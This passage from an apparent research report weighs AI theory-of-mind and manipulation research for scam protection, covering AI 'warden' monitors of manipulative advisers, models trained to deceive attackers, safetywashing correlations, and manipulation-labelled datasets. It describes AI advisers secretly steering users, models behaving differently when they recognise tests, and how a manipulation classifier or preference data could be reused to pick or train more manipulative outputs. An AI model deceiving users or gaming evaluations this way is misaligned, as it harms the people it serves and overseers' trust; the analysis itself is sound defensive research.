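Overseers started from a worse position than persuaders. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, lists several earlier games in which models, including GPT-4 in *Hoodwinked*, lied convincingly but were poor at noticing other players' lies.

An early attempt to close the gap used no training. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, asked GPT-4 to read a conversation and summarise each speaker's intent in turn. They then gave it the conversation and both summaries and asked whether there was manipulation. On dialogues from MentalManip, a collection based on film scripts, this reduced missed cases of manipulation from 187 to 130 and raised accuracy from 67.7% to 72.6%, though false alarms rose from 96 to 110.

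Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, with no mention of intentions, had already reduced the misses to 159, with 101 false alarms. Compared with that prompt, the intent summaries prevented 29 more misses but added 9 false alarms, a net gain of 20 correct answers in about 876 conversations. Similarly, ToMAP's modules added a modest amount to what general training had already achieved.

About 70% of the test conversations were manipulative, so the 110 false alarms came from only about 270 innocent ones, a rate of 41%. Most phone calls are honest, so a system with these error rates would flag too many of them to be usable on anyone's phone. Ma and colleagues tested only GPT-4, which is far behind current models. They checked 50 of the intent summaries by hand, and 82% identified the right manipulator. Judging intentions is hard for people too, since the two human checkers agreed on only 74% of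 these conversations.

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on this kind of reasoning. They used a simplified version of Avalon, a game in which three good players try to identify two evil ones who sabotage the group's missions. Language models wrote the dialogue for 250 games and, after each round, the private reasoning of one good player, the investigator. For every other player, the investigator considers why that player might be good or evil, sets a level of suspicion and states what the player believes. For strong suspects, it also states what they want others to think.

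The best detector, trained from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, named exactly the two evil players in 18 of 25 new games, compared with 12 for the untrained model. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, GPT-5.6 Sol got 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14. Guessing would get about four. Current frontier models are therefore much better at spotting lies in such games than the models listed in *WOLF*.

On 20 games played by people, the trained detector's judgements after each round improved, but its final verdict was exactly right in only 7 games. The untrained model got 4 right with the same prompt and 8 with a different one. Film scripts and synthetic games are easy to collect, but their dialogue isn't much like what a fraudster says on the phone.

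The larger problem is that Saad and colleagues' main results don't include a detector trained on the same games without the belief reasoning. Such a detector might have done just as well by learning which players had been on failed missions. AVCORP is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn to detect deception in a game, but weak evidence that it does so by modelling minds.

The strongest evidence that overseers protect real people comes from a system with no special theory of mind. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in, while talking to an AI adviser. In half of the conversations, the adviser secretly tried to steer them toward a bad choice. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block anything.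 Manipulative advisers succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was a weaker model than the adviser. Giving the adviser the user's personality scores didn't significantly help it.

The warden ran on an off-the-shelf model with a written prompt. Much of its success may come from its position, because it sees the whole conversation, has nothing to sell, and speaks to the user in private. Theory of mind could still reduce its errors about what the other party intends. In conversations with honest advisers, the warden lowered the rate of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. It mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering, and it treated an honest broker's interest in the best average return as suspicious.

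### The same training helps both sides

The studies so far give mental-state modelling to either the persuader or the overseer, not both at once. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether the skill can be reserved for protection. In its scenario, an attacker knows that an employee named Diana works in operations and wants to find out which team she is on. The defender, a model that knows the answer, has to play along and leave the attacker confident in a wrong one, because a refusal would only prompt the attacker to try elsewhere. To avoid contradicting what the attacker already knows, the defender must work out what that is.

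Xiao and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B with different rewards. One copy was rewarded only for correctly estimating what the attacker knew at the start. In the harder scenarios, where the attacker had some prior knowledge, its success at deceiving the attacker rose from 13.2% to 40.6%. Another copy was rewarded only for successful deception, and its accuracy about the attacker's prior knowledge rose from 36.0% to 49.0% across all scenarios. A copy trained with both rewards deceived the attacker 42.4% of the time in the harder scenarios, compared with 34.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 26.7% for GPT-5.4 without this training.

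The tripling under the accuracy reward alone is direct evidence for Nguyen's conjecture that better theory of mind makes models better at deception. A prompt told the model to mislead the attacker throughout, so the training made it more capable of deception without making it more inclined to deceive. A fraudster would give a model such a prompt too. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that others could train on the same kind of scenario with the goals reversed. Their attackers were language models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

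*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) also studies defenders who deceive. It models a contest between a scammer and an AI decoy that poses as a victim to gather intelligence. The decoy succeeded 22.9% of the time when neither side had improved. Its success rate fell to 11.7% if only the scammer got better at spotting decoys, but rose to 36.7% if both sides improved equally. This is the most encouraging result for defenders, but it comes from simulated episodes in a mathematical model and depends on how the model defines each side's improvement. It also applies only to defenders who take part in the conversation and can lie, unlike a warning on a pensioner's phone.

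### Which inferences favour the overseer

Research on inferring what a speaker wants someone else to believe, and why, probably helps overseers more than persuaders, because a persuader already knows its own intentions. A fraudster knows that he wants the pensioner's savings, but this is the main thing the program on her phone has to work out. Ma and colleagues prompted for this kind of inference, the investigator in AVCORP makes it about strong suspects, and the warden got it wrong with honest advisers.

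Overseers have only a partial advantage, because fraudsters can train their scripts against an intent detector and use intent inference to spot decoys. Saad and colleagues defend releasing their data on the grounds that all the reasoning in it is the investigator's and none of it plans a deception. Leaving out the deceiver's reasoning is a sensible precaution, but liars can still learn what to avoid from a record of what makes an investigator suspicious. The released data also includes the deceptive dialogue, which Saad and colleagues acknowledge a model could learn to imitate.

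Inferring what the target believes seems about equally useful to persuaders and overseers. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) proposes a scam-detection assistant that tracks how a user's suspicion changes during a call to time its help. ToMAP's attitude predictor does much the same for a persuader. A program that detects a person's growing doubt about a caller could advise that person to hang up or advise the caller to change the subject.

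Learning to draw out hidden beliefs by asking questions seems to favour the persuader. The pensioner's own program can ask her directly whether she thinks the caller is from the bank, and she has every reason to answer truthfully. A fraudster whose target is guarded has to find out indirectly, which o3 failed to do against the rational bot. Training models to do this would remove one of the few weaknesses researchers have measured in AI persuaders. Good tutors and doctors need the same skill, so a funder might still want to pay for it, but it shouldn't count as protective research.

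### The missing experiment

These judgements rest on studies that used different models, tasks and measures, so ToMAP's 2.88 points of agreement and Ma and colleagues' 20 extra correct answers can't be compared directly. A matched experiment would train one copy of a model to infer beliefs and intentions, rewarding only accuracy as Xiao and colleagues did, and give a second copy the same amount of training on something unrelated to minds. Each copy would then act as persuader and as overseer in conversations with people, in all four pairings, and the researchers would count how many people made the harmful choice. They would also need honest conversations, to count false alarms, and conversations with no overseer.

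The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 30% of people make the harmful choice when neither side has the extra training, reliably detecting a fall to 20% takes about 290 people per pairing, and a fall to 26% takes nearly 2,000. Moore and colleagues planned for 200 games per condition in their role-play experiment, then halved the target because so many participants dropped out.

Conversations with no overseer matter because nothing there offsets the persuader's gain. Suppose the training helps both sides, reducing harmful choices from 30% to 26% where an overseer is present but raising them from 65% to 70% where there is none. The starting points are close to Wachowiak and colleagues' results, but the changes are invented. If a share c of conversations has an overseer, the overall change is 5 × (1 − c) − 4 × c percentage points, which is zero when c is 5/9. Harmful choices therefore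 rise overall unless more than about 56% of conversations have an overseer, even though they fall in the conversations that do.

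## Measuring whether a social benchmark tracks general capability

The matched experiment would be expensive. As a cheaper first check, a funder can calculate a benchmark's capability correlation from existing scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. They name grant applications as one place where this happens.

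### How the method works

The method starts with a table with a row for each model and a column for each test of general ability. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models with downloadable weights and twelve tests, including school maths problems and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

1. Put the tests on a common scale. From each score, subtract that test's average across the models, then divide by its standard deviation. A score of 1 now means one standard deviation better than average, whether the test was easy or hard.
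2. Find the first principal component. This is the set of weights, one per test, that spreads the models out as widely as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Models that do well on one ability test tend to do well on the others, so all the weights come out positive and the result resembles an average. For the chat models, this one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the twelve columns.
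3. Multiply each model's scores by the weights and add them up to get its capability score. If the twelve weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on everything would score 3.46. The best model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored 4.85. The worst, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, scored −7.56.
4. Rank the models by capability score, rank them again by the safety benchmark (reversed if necessary, so that a higher score is always safer), and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

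When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they have nothing to do with each other.

### An example with five models

Suppose a funder has scores for five models on two benchmarks. One tests whether a model can spot a scam call. The other measures candour, meaning how often a model acting as a sales assistant corrects a customer's false belief. Rank 1 is the lowest score in each column.

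| Model | Capability rank | Scam-detection rank | d² | Candour rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 36 |

The rank correlation with general capability is ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9 for scam detection and ρ = 1 − (6 × 36)/(5 × 24) = −0.8 for candour. The scam-detection ranking is almost the same as the capability ranking, so a stronger model F would probably do better still. The candour ranking is nearly the reverse, and F may well be less candid than A. Other things being equal, a grant for candour would change more than one for scam detection.

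Five models are too few to rely on. They can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orders give a rank correlation of 0.9 or more, so a benchmark unrelated to general capability would reach 0.9 by chance about 4% of the time.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

To decide what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues looked at tests that people already regard as similar. Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and the ability tests in their table correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. They call anything below 40% low. Their results for three social benchmarks follow.

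| Benchmark | What it scores | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm to others in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

The 40% rule takes the sign into account, so −66.8% counts as "low" even though sycophancy is related to capability. The stronger chat models were more sycophantic, so scaling would be expected to make sycophancy worse. The MACHIAVELLI figure is less alarming than it looks, because the scores hardly differed between models and a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences.

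Knowledge seems to rise with capability here while behaviour does not, which resembles the distinction between capability and propensity. Ren and colleagues offer this only as a possible distinction and warn against relying on it without measuring. Results in their appendix support this warning. The part of ETHICS about duties tests knowledge as much as the other four parts do, but its correlation with capability was 38.8%, just under the threshold, while theirs ranged from 50.9% to 75.0%. For behaviour, MACHIAVELLI's score for ethical violations correlated with capability at −52.9% among chat models and 8.3% among base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants.

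It is also hard to tell which side of the 40% line a benchmark falls on. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70%. Eight of the 26 were different sizes of the same Qwen model, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge from behaviour within a single test. The researchers gave each model a prompt with a reason to state something false, then asked neutrally about the same fact to establish what it believed. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with accurate beliefs and −59.9% with honesty. Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. A model counts as honest whenever it doesn't lie, and a model with no consistent belief can't lie, so small models may score as honest because they know little.

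### Tests of emotional intelligence and theory of mind

EQ-Bench (Paech, 2023) is the clearest case of a social test that tracks general ability. It gives models short, tense dialogues written by GPT-4 and asks them to rate how strongly a character would feel each of four emotions at the end. Models score higher the closer their ratings are to Paech's own. EQ-Bench scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with MMLU scores and 0.94 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Across the 16 models with both EQ-Bench and MMLU scores, the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, is about 0.94, higher than Ren and colleagues found for ETHICS.

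Paech counted EQ-Bench's correlation with MMLU in its favour, because he wanted sixty questions that could stand in for a long general exam. For a funder who wants protection to arrive early, the same correlation suggests that scaling alone will produce this kind of emotional understanding. Paech also used the correlation to argue that EQ-Bench was better than SECEU, an earlier test that had a similar question format but agreed only weakly with EQ-Bench. That argument would favour any test of general ability, whatever its questions were about. The 16 models ranged from 27% to 86% on MMLU, and almost any reasoning test would rank such a mixed group in roughly the same order.

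For theory of mind, the evidence is mostly qualitative. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with more parameters and training data tend to score higher on theory-of-mind tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes the skill as a by-product of scaling. ToMBench, a widely used test with eight kinds of task in English and Chinese, seems to have no published correlation with general capability, though anyone with the scores could compute one in an afternoon.

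The link looks weaker when models have to converse or act. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ranked 11 models by how well they make people feel heard, and reported that the ranking differed markedly from Chatbot Arena's. The published scores give a Spearman correlation of about 0.68 between the two rankings, so they are far from independent. GPT-4.1 alone accounts for half of the disagreement, since it came eighth on Chatbot Arena and second on the paper's test.

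Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Arena*, paid trained annotators to compare 15 models playing characters in social situations, such as a reunion between two former colleagues whose careers have diverged. They call social intelligence "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving because some models with similar scores in coding and science did very differently in the arena, but they report no correlation coefficient. Small models still came last, which suggests that the two abilities are related. Their more useful finding may be that models were much worse at choosing what to do than at understanding the characters, the same gap that Saxena and colleagues found in small models.

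*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the sharpest split, between questions with a right answer, such as identifying a hidden emotion, and open-ended emotional conversation. GPT-5 came second of nine models on the questions. In conversation, it came last in Chinese and eighth in English, partly because it tended to offer lists of possible solutions. The nine models' rankings on the two halves of the test had a correlation of about −0.3 in each language. *AttuneBench* (2026) similarly found that the rankings of 11 models on separate emotional skills were largely independent.

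Emotional intelligence is too broad a category for a single correlation with general ability to describe. Tests of recognizing what somebody feels seem to track general ability closely, while tests of how to respond track it loosely or not at all. A fraudster needs both skills, but the program on the pensioner's phone mostly needs the first.

### Detecting manipulation

Benchmarks for recognising manipulation don't seem to have published capability correlations either. The nearest substitute is R-Judge, which asks a model whether a record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe, much as a phone program has to decide whether a call is. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran it on models from 2024 and 2025 and compared the results with MMLU for 20 of them. The answer depended on the metric:

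- F1, which combines the share of unsafe records caught with the share of alarms that were right, correlated at 0.76.
- Specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly passed, correlated at 0.16.

F1 is also a poor headline number because a program that gives the same answer every time can score well. If a share p of the cases is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). On R-Judge, p is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69, which beat five of the 21 models with valid results. About 70% of the MentalManip conversations that Ma and colleagues used were manipulative, so a program that always answered "manipulative" would score about 0.82.

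The phone program needs high specificity above all, because most calls are honest. This evidence suggests that general progress is least likely to provide it, so a grant would be better spent on reducing false alarms than on catching more scams. The evidence is shaky, though, because the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 when Wang, Han and colleagues had tested only nine models.

### Newer models

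Nobody seems to have repeated the whole of *Safetywashing* on models from 2025 and 2026, but the part of its method that measures general ability still works. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) covers 421 models and finds that a single component explains 79.4% of the variation in their scores, a little more than in 2024. The benchmarks have an average correlation of 0.79 with each other. If ability tests now correlate that closely, a social benchmark with a correlation of 0.6 stands out from them more than it would have in 2024, and a funder might want to move the threshold.

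The evidence on safety comes from smaller studies. Wang, Han and colleagues combined MMLU with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to score general knowledge. This score correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The −0.44 fits the 2024 results on sycophancy, but it comes from only 21 models. The same study shows how unstable correlations from small samples can be. Among its first seven models, those better at labeling safe records as safe on R-Judge seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The −0.3 correlation in Lv and colleagues' test is uncertain for the same reason, since it comes from nine models.

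### What a correlation can't settle

Ren and colleagues found a 0.94 correlation between EQ-Bench and MMLU scores, but they compared finished models that differed in size, data and training all at once. The correlation therefore doesn't show that training a model on emotional dialogues would raise its general ability. To test whether a project on social skills would also speed up general capability, researchers need to train one copy of a model on the social task and then retest it on ability tests and persuasion. Xiao and colleagues did something like this for deception when they rewarded a model only for estimating what an attacker knew.

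*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, so anything else that improves from year to year will also appear to track capability. If every developer worked hard to reduce manipulation and deliberately cut it a little in each release, a manipulation benchmark would correlate highly with capability. A funder might then conclude that manipulation was declining on its own and stop paying for the work that was reducing it. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would help, but it would leave fewer models to compare.

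Saturation instead lowers a benchmark's correlation with general capability. Once most models are near the top of a test, their order depends mostly on luck. If one model truly gets 98% of questions right and another gets 96%, the weaker one will score higher in roughly one run in seven of a hundred-question test. As the correlation falls towards zero, a saturated benchmark starts to look as if it measures something relevant to safety and distinct from general capability. Ren and colleagues found most models near 100% on MoralChoice, a test of moral judgement, and GPT-5's nearly perfect results on a false-belief task suggest that the simplest theory-of-mind tests are saturated too. Paech predicted that at the top of EQ-Bench, differences in score would increasingly reflect different readings of the dialogues.

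A low correlation with general capability does not prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that scored models at random would also show a low correlation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a further weakness of behavioural tests, which is that models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently than they would in real use. If stronger models are better at recognising tests, they will look better behaved on a propensity benchmark without being so.

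### When a skill that tracks capability still matters

An applicant whose benchmark correlates at 80% with general capability can reasonably reply that the skill is still necessary. A program can't protect the pensioner if it can't work out what a caller wants her to believe. Ren and colleagues don't dispute that such skills are useful, but they argue that extra effort should go to problems that will remain, or get worse, as models grow.

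The case for working on a social skill that correlates highly with general capability is strongest when the person it protects won't be using the largest model. Her phone may have to run a small one, because of cost or because she doesn't want her calls sent to a company's servers. Small models lag far behind on such a skill, so a project that transfers it to them could protect her years sooner.

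The safety case for a capability-linked project is weaker when attackers benefit from the same progress. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it can do more harm. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern with a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. When they scored ignorance as safe, the correlation between safety scores and capability was −88.6%. Suppose a phone program is meant to protect a pensioner from fraud. If a better model improves the fraudster's scripts as much as the program's judgement, the pensioner is no safer, so a capability-linked project needs some reason to expect that defenders will benefit first.

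Applicants can also separate their own contribution from the general trend by keeping the model fixed. For example, the Brier score is a common measure of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that it correlated at 95.5% with accuracy across chat models, because accurate models get good Brier scores almost regardless of their calibration. A measure without the accuracy component correlated at only 20.1%. On a single model, however, the Brier score can fairly compare two ways of improving calibration.

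Ren and colleagues doubt that developers will stick to fixed-model comparisons, since a popular benchmark creates pressure to raise the score by any means. A funder can make the comparison a condition of the grant. The scam-call team would test its classifier against the same base model without the extra training, count false alarms separately, and report the model's MMLU score before and after. If false alarms fall by half and the MMLU score hasn't changed, the improvement came from the project rather than from a more capable model.

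## Datasets and classifiers that recognise manipulation, and their reuse in training

The scam-call team could build on existing work. Since 2024, several groups have published conversation datasets labelled for manipulation and trained classifiers on them. Their results give a funder some idea of how reliable such labels are, how well a classifier would work on the pensioner's phone, and how a fraudster could use it.

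### How researchers build and label the datasets

The first of these datasets was *MentalManip*, the collection of film dialogues on which Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built it from a public corpus of about 220,000 exchanges between film characters. Manipulation is rare even in films, so they used 175 typical phrases and a small classifier to find likely candidates. Seventeen college students then labelled the candidates, with three students reading each one. They decided whether the dialogue contained manipulation, which of eleven techniques the manipulator used (such as denial, intimidation or playing the victim), and which of five weaknesses in the victim the manipulator exploited (such as naivety, dependency or low self-esteem). After quality checks, 4,000 dialogues remained.

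Film dialogue is stylised, so Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, built the ReaMent dataset from automatic transcripts of unscripted web videos. They used a language model and the MentalManip phrases to narrow 102,000 sampled dialogues to about 9,400 candidates, had three students label each one, and kept 5,000. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) introduces MultiManip, a dataset of 220 dialogues among several people. They come from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants have an incentive to manipulate each other.

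Newer datasets cover manipulation by chatbots. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three language models write conversations in which a chatbot steers a user towards a particular choice, such as paying for a faster queue at airport security. The prompt told the model to use one of seven manipulative tactics, to be persuasive, or just to be helpful. Seven people then rated 553 of the conversations, and found manipulation in 84% of those with a manipulative prompt, 75% of those where the prompt asked only for persuasion, and 10% of the helpful ones. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandão, 2025) describes a narrower set from the same research group, with 630 generated conversations for spotting product recommendations that the user never asked for. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) has only 401 entries, each pairing a harmful reply with a safe alternative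 and an expert's explanation.

| Dataset | Material | Size | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| MentalManip | Film scripts | 4,000 | 0.60 |
| ReaMent | Web videos | 5,000 | 0.52 |
| MultiManip | Reality show, several speakers | 220 | 0.43 |
| ChatbotManip | Conversations written by models | 553 | 0.61 |
| DarkPatterns-LLM | Model replies and expert-written scenarios | 401 | 0.68 |

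The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, except for ChatbotManip, where it gives Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. Both are 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In ReaMent, all three annotators agreed on 67% of the dialogues, so pairs of annotators agreed about 78% of the time. Chance would have produced about 54%, so the kappa is (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.52.

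Annotators agreed less on web videos than on films, and least on the reality show. Different people labelled each set, so this may be a coincidence, but it would also make sense if films signal manipulation more clearly than real life does. The definition of manipulation probably lowers agreement too. ReaMent's annotators used the one from MentalManip, which defines manipulation as using language to influence someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. Read literally, this definition includes an honest salesman who changes a customer's mind.

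Annotators for ChatbotManip agreed less about specific tactics than about manipulation in general. Alpha was 0.61 for general manipulation, but 0.23 for guilt-tripping and 0.17 for negging, which means making people feel bad about themselves and implying that compliance would fix it. Agreement seems to be much higher when coders judge a narrower situation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), they judged only how companion chatbots replied when a user said goodbye, and their agreement was above 0.9. The scam-call team has another advantage, since a bank can often find out afterwards whether a call was a fraud. Labels can then be based on what happened to the money instead of on opinions of the caller's tone.

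### The mistakes that classifiers make

The best-documented error is confusing rudeness with manipulation. Wang and colleagues gave three models the 899 dialogues that all their annotators had judged harmless. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 of them as manipulative, Llama-2-13B flagged 879, and Llama-2-7B flagged all but four. GPT-4 tended to flag dialogues that contained profanity but no manipulation. Training Llama-2-13B on existing datasets of hate speech and other toxic language hardly improved its results. On a pensioner's phone, a classifier with this bias could flag her grandson for swearing and miss a courteous scammer pretending to be from her bank.

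Gao and colleagues give an example of each kind of mistake. One classifier detected guilt-tripping in a harmless exchange because the speakers changed the subject abruptly and used emotional language. It also missed the manipulation in a film speech that urged the hero Wolverine to join a war by appealing to shared identity and the need for sacrifice, because the speech contained no threats or lies, though a patient fraudster could use similar language.

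Models are even worse at naming the manipulation technique. When GPT-4 Turbo labelled a MentalManip dialogue as "playing the victim", it was right 6% of the time. With the best prompt Khanna and colleagues tried, GPT-4o got an F1 of 0.37 on the techniques in MultiManip. That figure is doubtful because their paper gives a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.20 for the same test, and F1 can't be higher than both if all three are averaged the same way.

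Results for newer models are mixed. On ReaMent's 671 test dialogues, of which 70% are manipulative, GPT-5 Chat was right 70.9% of the time, about what a program would get by always answering "manipulative". Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 62.7% of the time. Gao and colleagues did better with much smaller models that they trained specially. Their best, built on Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, was right 81.2% of the time. It caught 392 of the 472 manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 46 of the 199 non-manipulative ones, a false-alarm rate of 23%. Asking Phi-3.5-mini without this training to summarise each speaker's intent, the prompt that had helped GPT-4 on film dialogues, lowered its accuracy from 71.7% to 68.3%.

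In ChatbotManip, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an F1 of 0.91 at detecting manipulation in general. A small trained classifier scored 0.81, hardly better than the roughly 0.80 it would get by flagging everything.

A classifier's error rates in one setting are also a poor guide to its error rates in another. GPT-5 Chat caught 94.5% of the manipulative dialogues in ReaMent but only 45.7% in LegalCon, a set of about a thousand courtroom exchanges. How often models manipulate also depends on the setting. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six frontier models by how often they manipulated in each of six environments, from negotiation to work as agents. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.055, so the most manipulative model in one environment was hardly more likely than any other to be the most manipulative in another. The scam-call team should therefore test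 on scam calls, and a good score on film scripts shouldn't count for much in its application.

### How many warnings would be right

Most of these datasets are about two-thirds manipulative, and real conversations are not. Suppose 1% of conversations are manipulative, and a classifier catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations, it catches 80 of the 100 manipulative ones and flags 990 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Only 80 of its 1,070 flags, about 7.5%, are correct. In general,

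share of flags that are correct = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of conversations that are manipulative, s is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. With p at 1%, catching every manipulative conversation would raise the figure only to 9.2%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 13.9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

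Gao and colleagues' best model caught 83% of manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 23% of innocent ones. If 1% of dialogues were manipulative, about 3.5% of its flags would be correct. That estimate may be too low, because an earlier filter had flagged many of ReaMent's innocent dialogues as suspicious, and ordinary chat should be easier to classify correctly. It may also be too high, because Gao and colleagues tested only on dialogues that all three annotators had agreed about.

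This effect appeared when Wang and colleagues built MentalManip. They ran GPT-4 Turbo over the whole film corpus and checked 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged. Only 464 of these, or 34%, were manipulative. On the finished dataset, where most dialogues are manipulative, 79% of its flags were correct.

A classifier's flags are more reliable where manipulation is common. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, 37.4% of the chatbots' replies to a goodbye were manipulative. At that rate, about 83% of flags would be correct from a classifier that catches 80% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. A regulator auditing companion apps could therefore find the classifier useful, even though it would mostly give false alarms to a pensioner who rarely encounters manipulation.

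The harm done by a false alarm also depends on who receives it. Gao and colleagues advise using such systems only to support human decisions, but at a 1% rate a bank clerk would have to check about thirteen flags to find one real case. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that shows users the manipulative tactics of an AI assistant. The study's categories of user response ranged from questioning the assistant's evidence to ordering it to stop. A false alarm matters less there because the user can ask the assistant to justify itself.

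False alarms do the least harm when nobody sees them. A company could have a classifier check each reply its sales assistant drafts, and have the assistant write another if the draft is flagged. If, as before, 1% of drafts are manipulative and the classifier flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest, about one draft in nine would need rewriting, and the share of manipulative replies that reach customers would fall from 1% to about 0.2%. The classifier is good enough for this even though more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong, provided that the company wants to use it.

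### Using the scorer to choose the most manipulative draft

A fraudster can reverse this arrangement by generating several drafts and sending the one with the highest score. False alarms hardly matter to him, because if half of his drafts are manipulative, 89% of those flagged by the classifier in the example really are manipulative.

The benefit of choosing among k drafts is roughly

gain ≈ r × σ × (expected maximum of k draws)

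Here σ is the standard deviation of whatever the chooser cares about, such as how strongly each draft sways its reader, and r is the correlation between that and the classifier's score. The last term is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of k random scores will be on average, if scores are normally distributed. For k = 12 it is about 1.63. The score is only loosely related to the real effect, so the chooser gets only a fraction r of that advantage. With r = 0.3, the gain is about 0.49σ, which makes the chosen draft stronger than about 69% of ordinary drafts.

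| Drafts | Expected maximum | Gain when r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17σ |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.49σ |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97σ |

The company that sends the lowest-scoring draft gains the same amount in the other direction, so the formula favours neither side unless r differs between them. The value of r may well be lower for the fraudster, because the labels in these datasets record whether a reader noticed manipulation, and he wants a script that works on someone who doesn't notice. The most blatant of his twelve drafts might be the worst for that purpose. The r of 0.3 is an illustration, and the true figure for him could be close to zero.

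Funders should treat a scorer of belief change as riskier than a scorer of manipulation, even when both come from teams that want to protect people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports on 1,035 participants who asked chatbots for practical advice, and uses the data to predict how far their beliefs would shift. Some of the chatbots had hidden harmful incentives. That prediction would help an overseer decide which conversations are dangerous, but it is also much closer than a manipulation score to what a fraudster would want to maximise. Researchers have already built a reward model for persuasion, which is a model that scores outputs so that another model can be trained or steered toward high scores.

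Contro and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could use ChatbotManip to train manipulative systems, and argue that its small size largely removes the risk. This is a fair argument about training a chatbot on the 553 conversations, but it doesn't cover the classifier they trained on the same conversations, which anybody could use to rank drafts. Small datasets can also be expanded, as Gao and colleagues did by having a language model combine pairs of manipulative dialogues into new ones for training. For 95 of the 98 new dialogues they checked, at least two of three evaluators judged that the dialogue was still manipulative.

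The better defence of ChatbotManip is that it adds little to what anyone can already do. Ordinary models wrote its manipulative conversations when prompted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training, recognised the tactics about as well as the trained classifier did. A fraudster who wants to score text for manipulation can therefore prompt an existing model, but a bank can do the same, so the dataset also does less to bring protection forward. To show that a new dataset brings protection forward, a classifier trained on it would have to outperform a prompted current model, preferably by raising fewer false alarms.

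DarkPatterns-LLM needs the least adapting for reuse in training. It pairs harmful replies with safe ones, a format developers already use to train a model to prefer one kind of reply, so anyone who swapped the two columns would train the model to prefer the harmful replies. The effect would probably be modest because the dataset has only 401 pairs.

### Training against a detector

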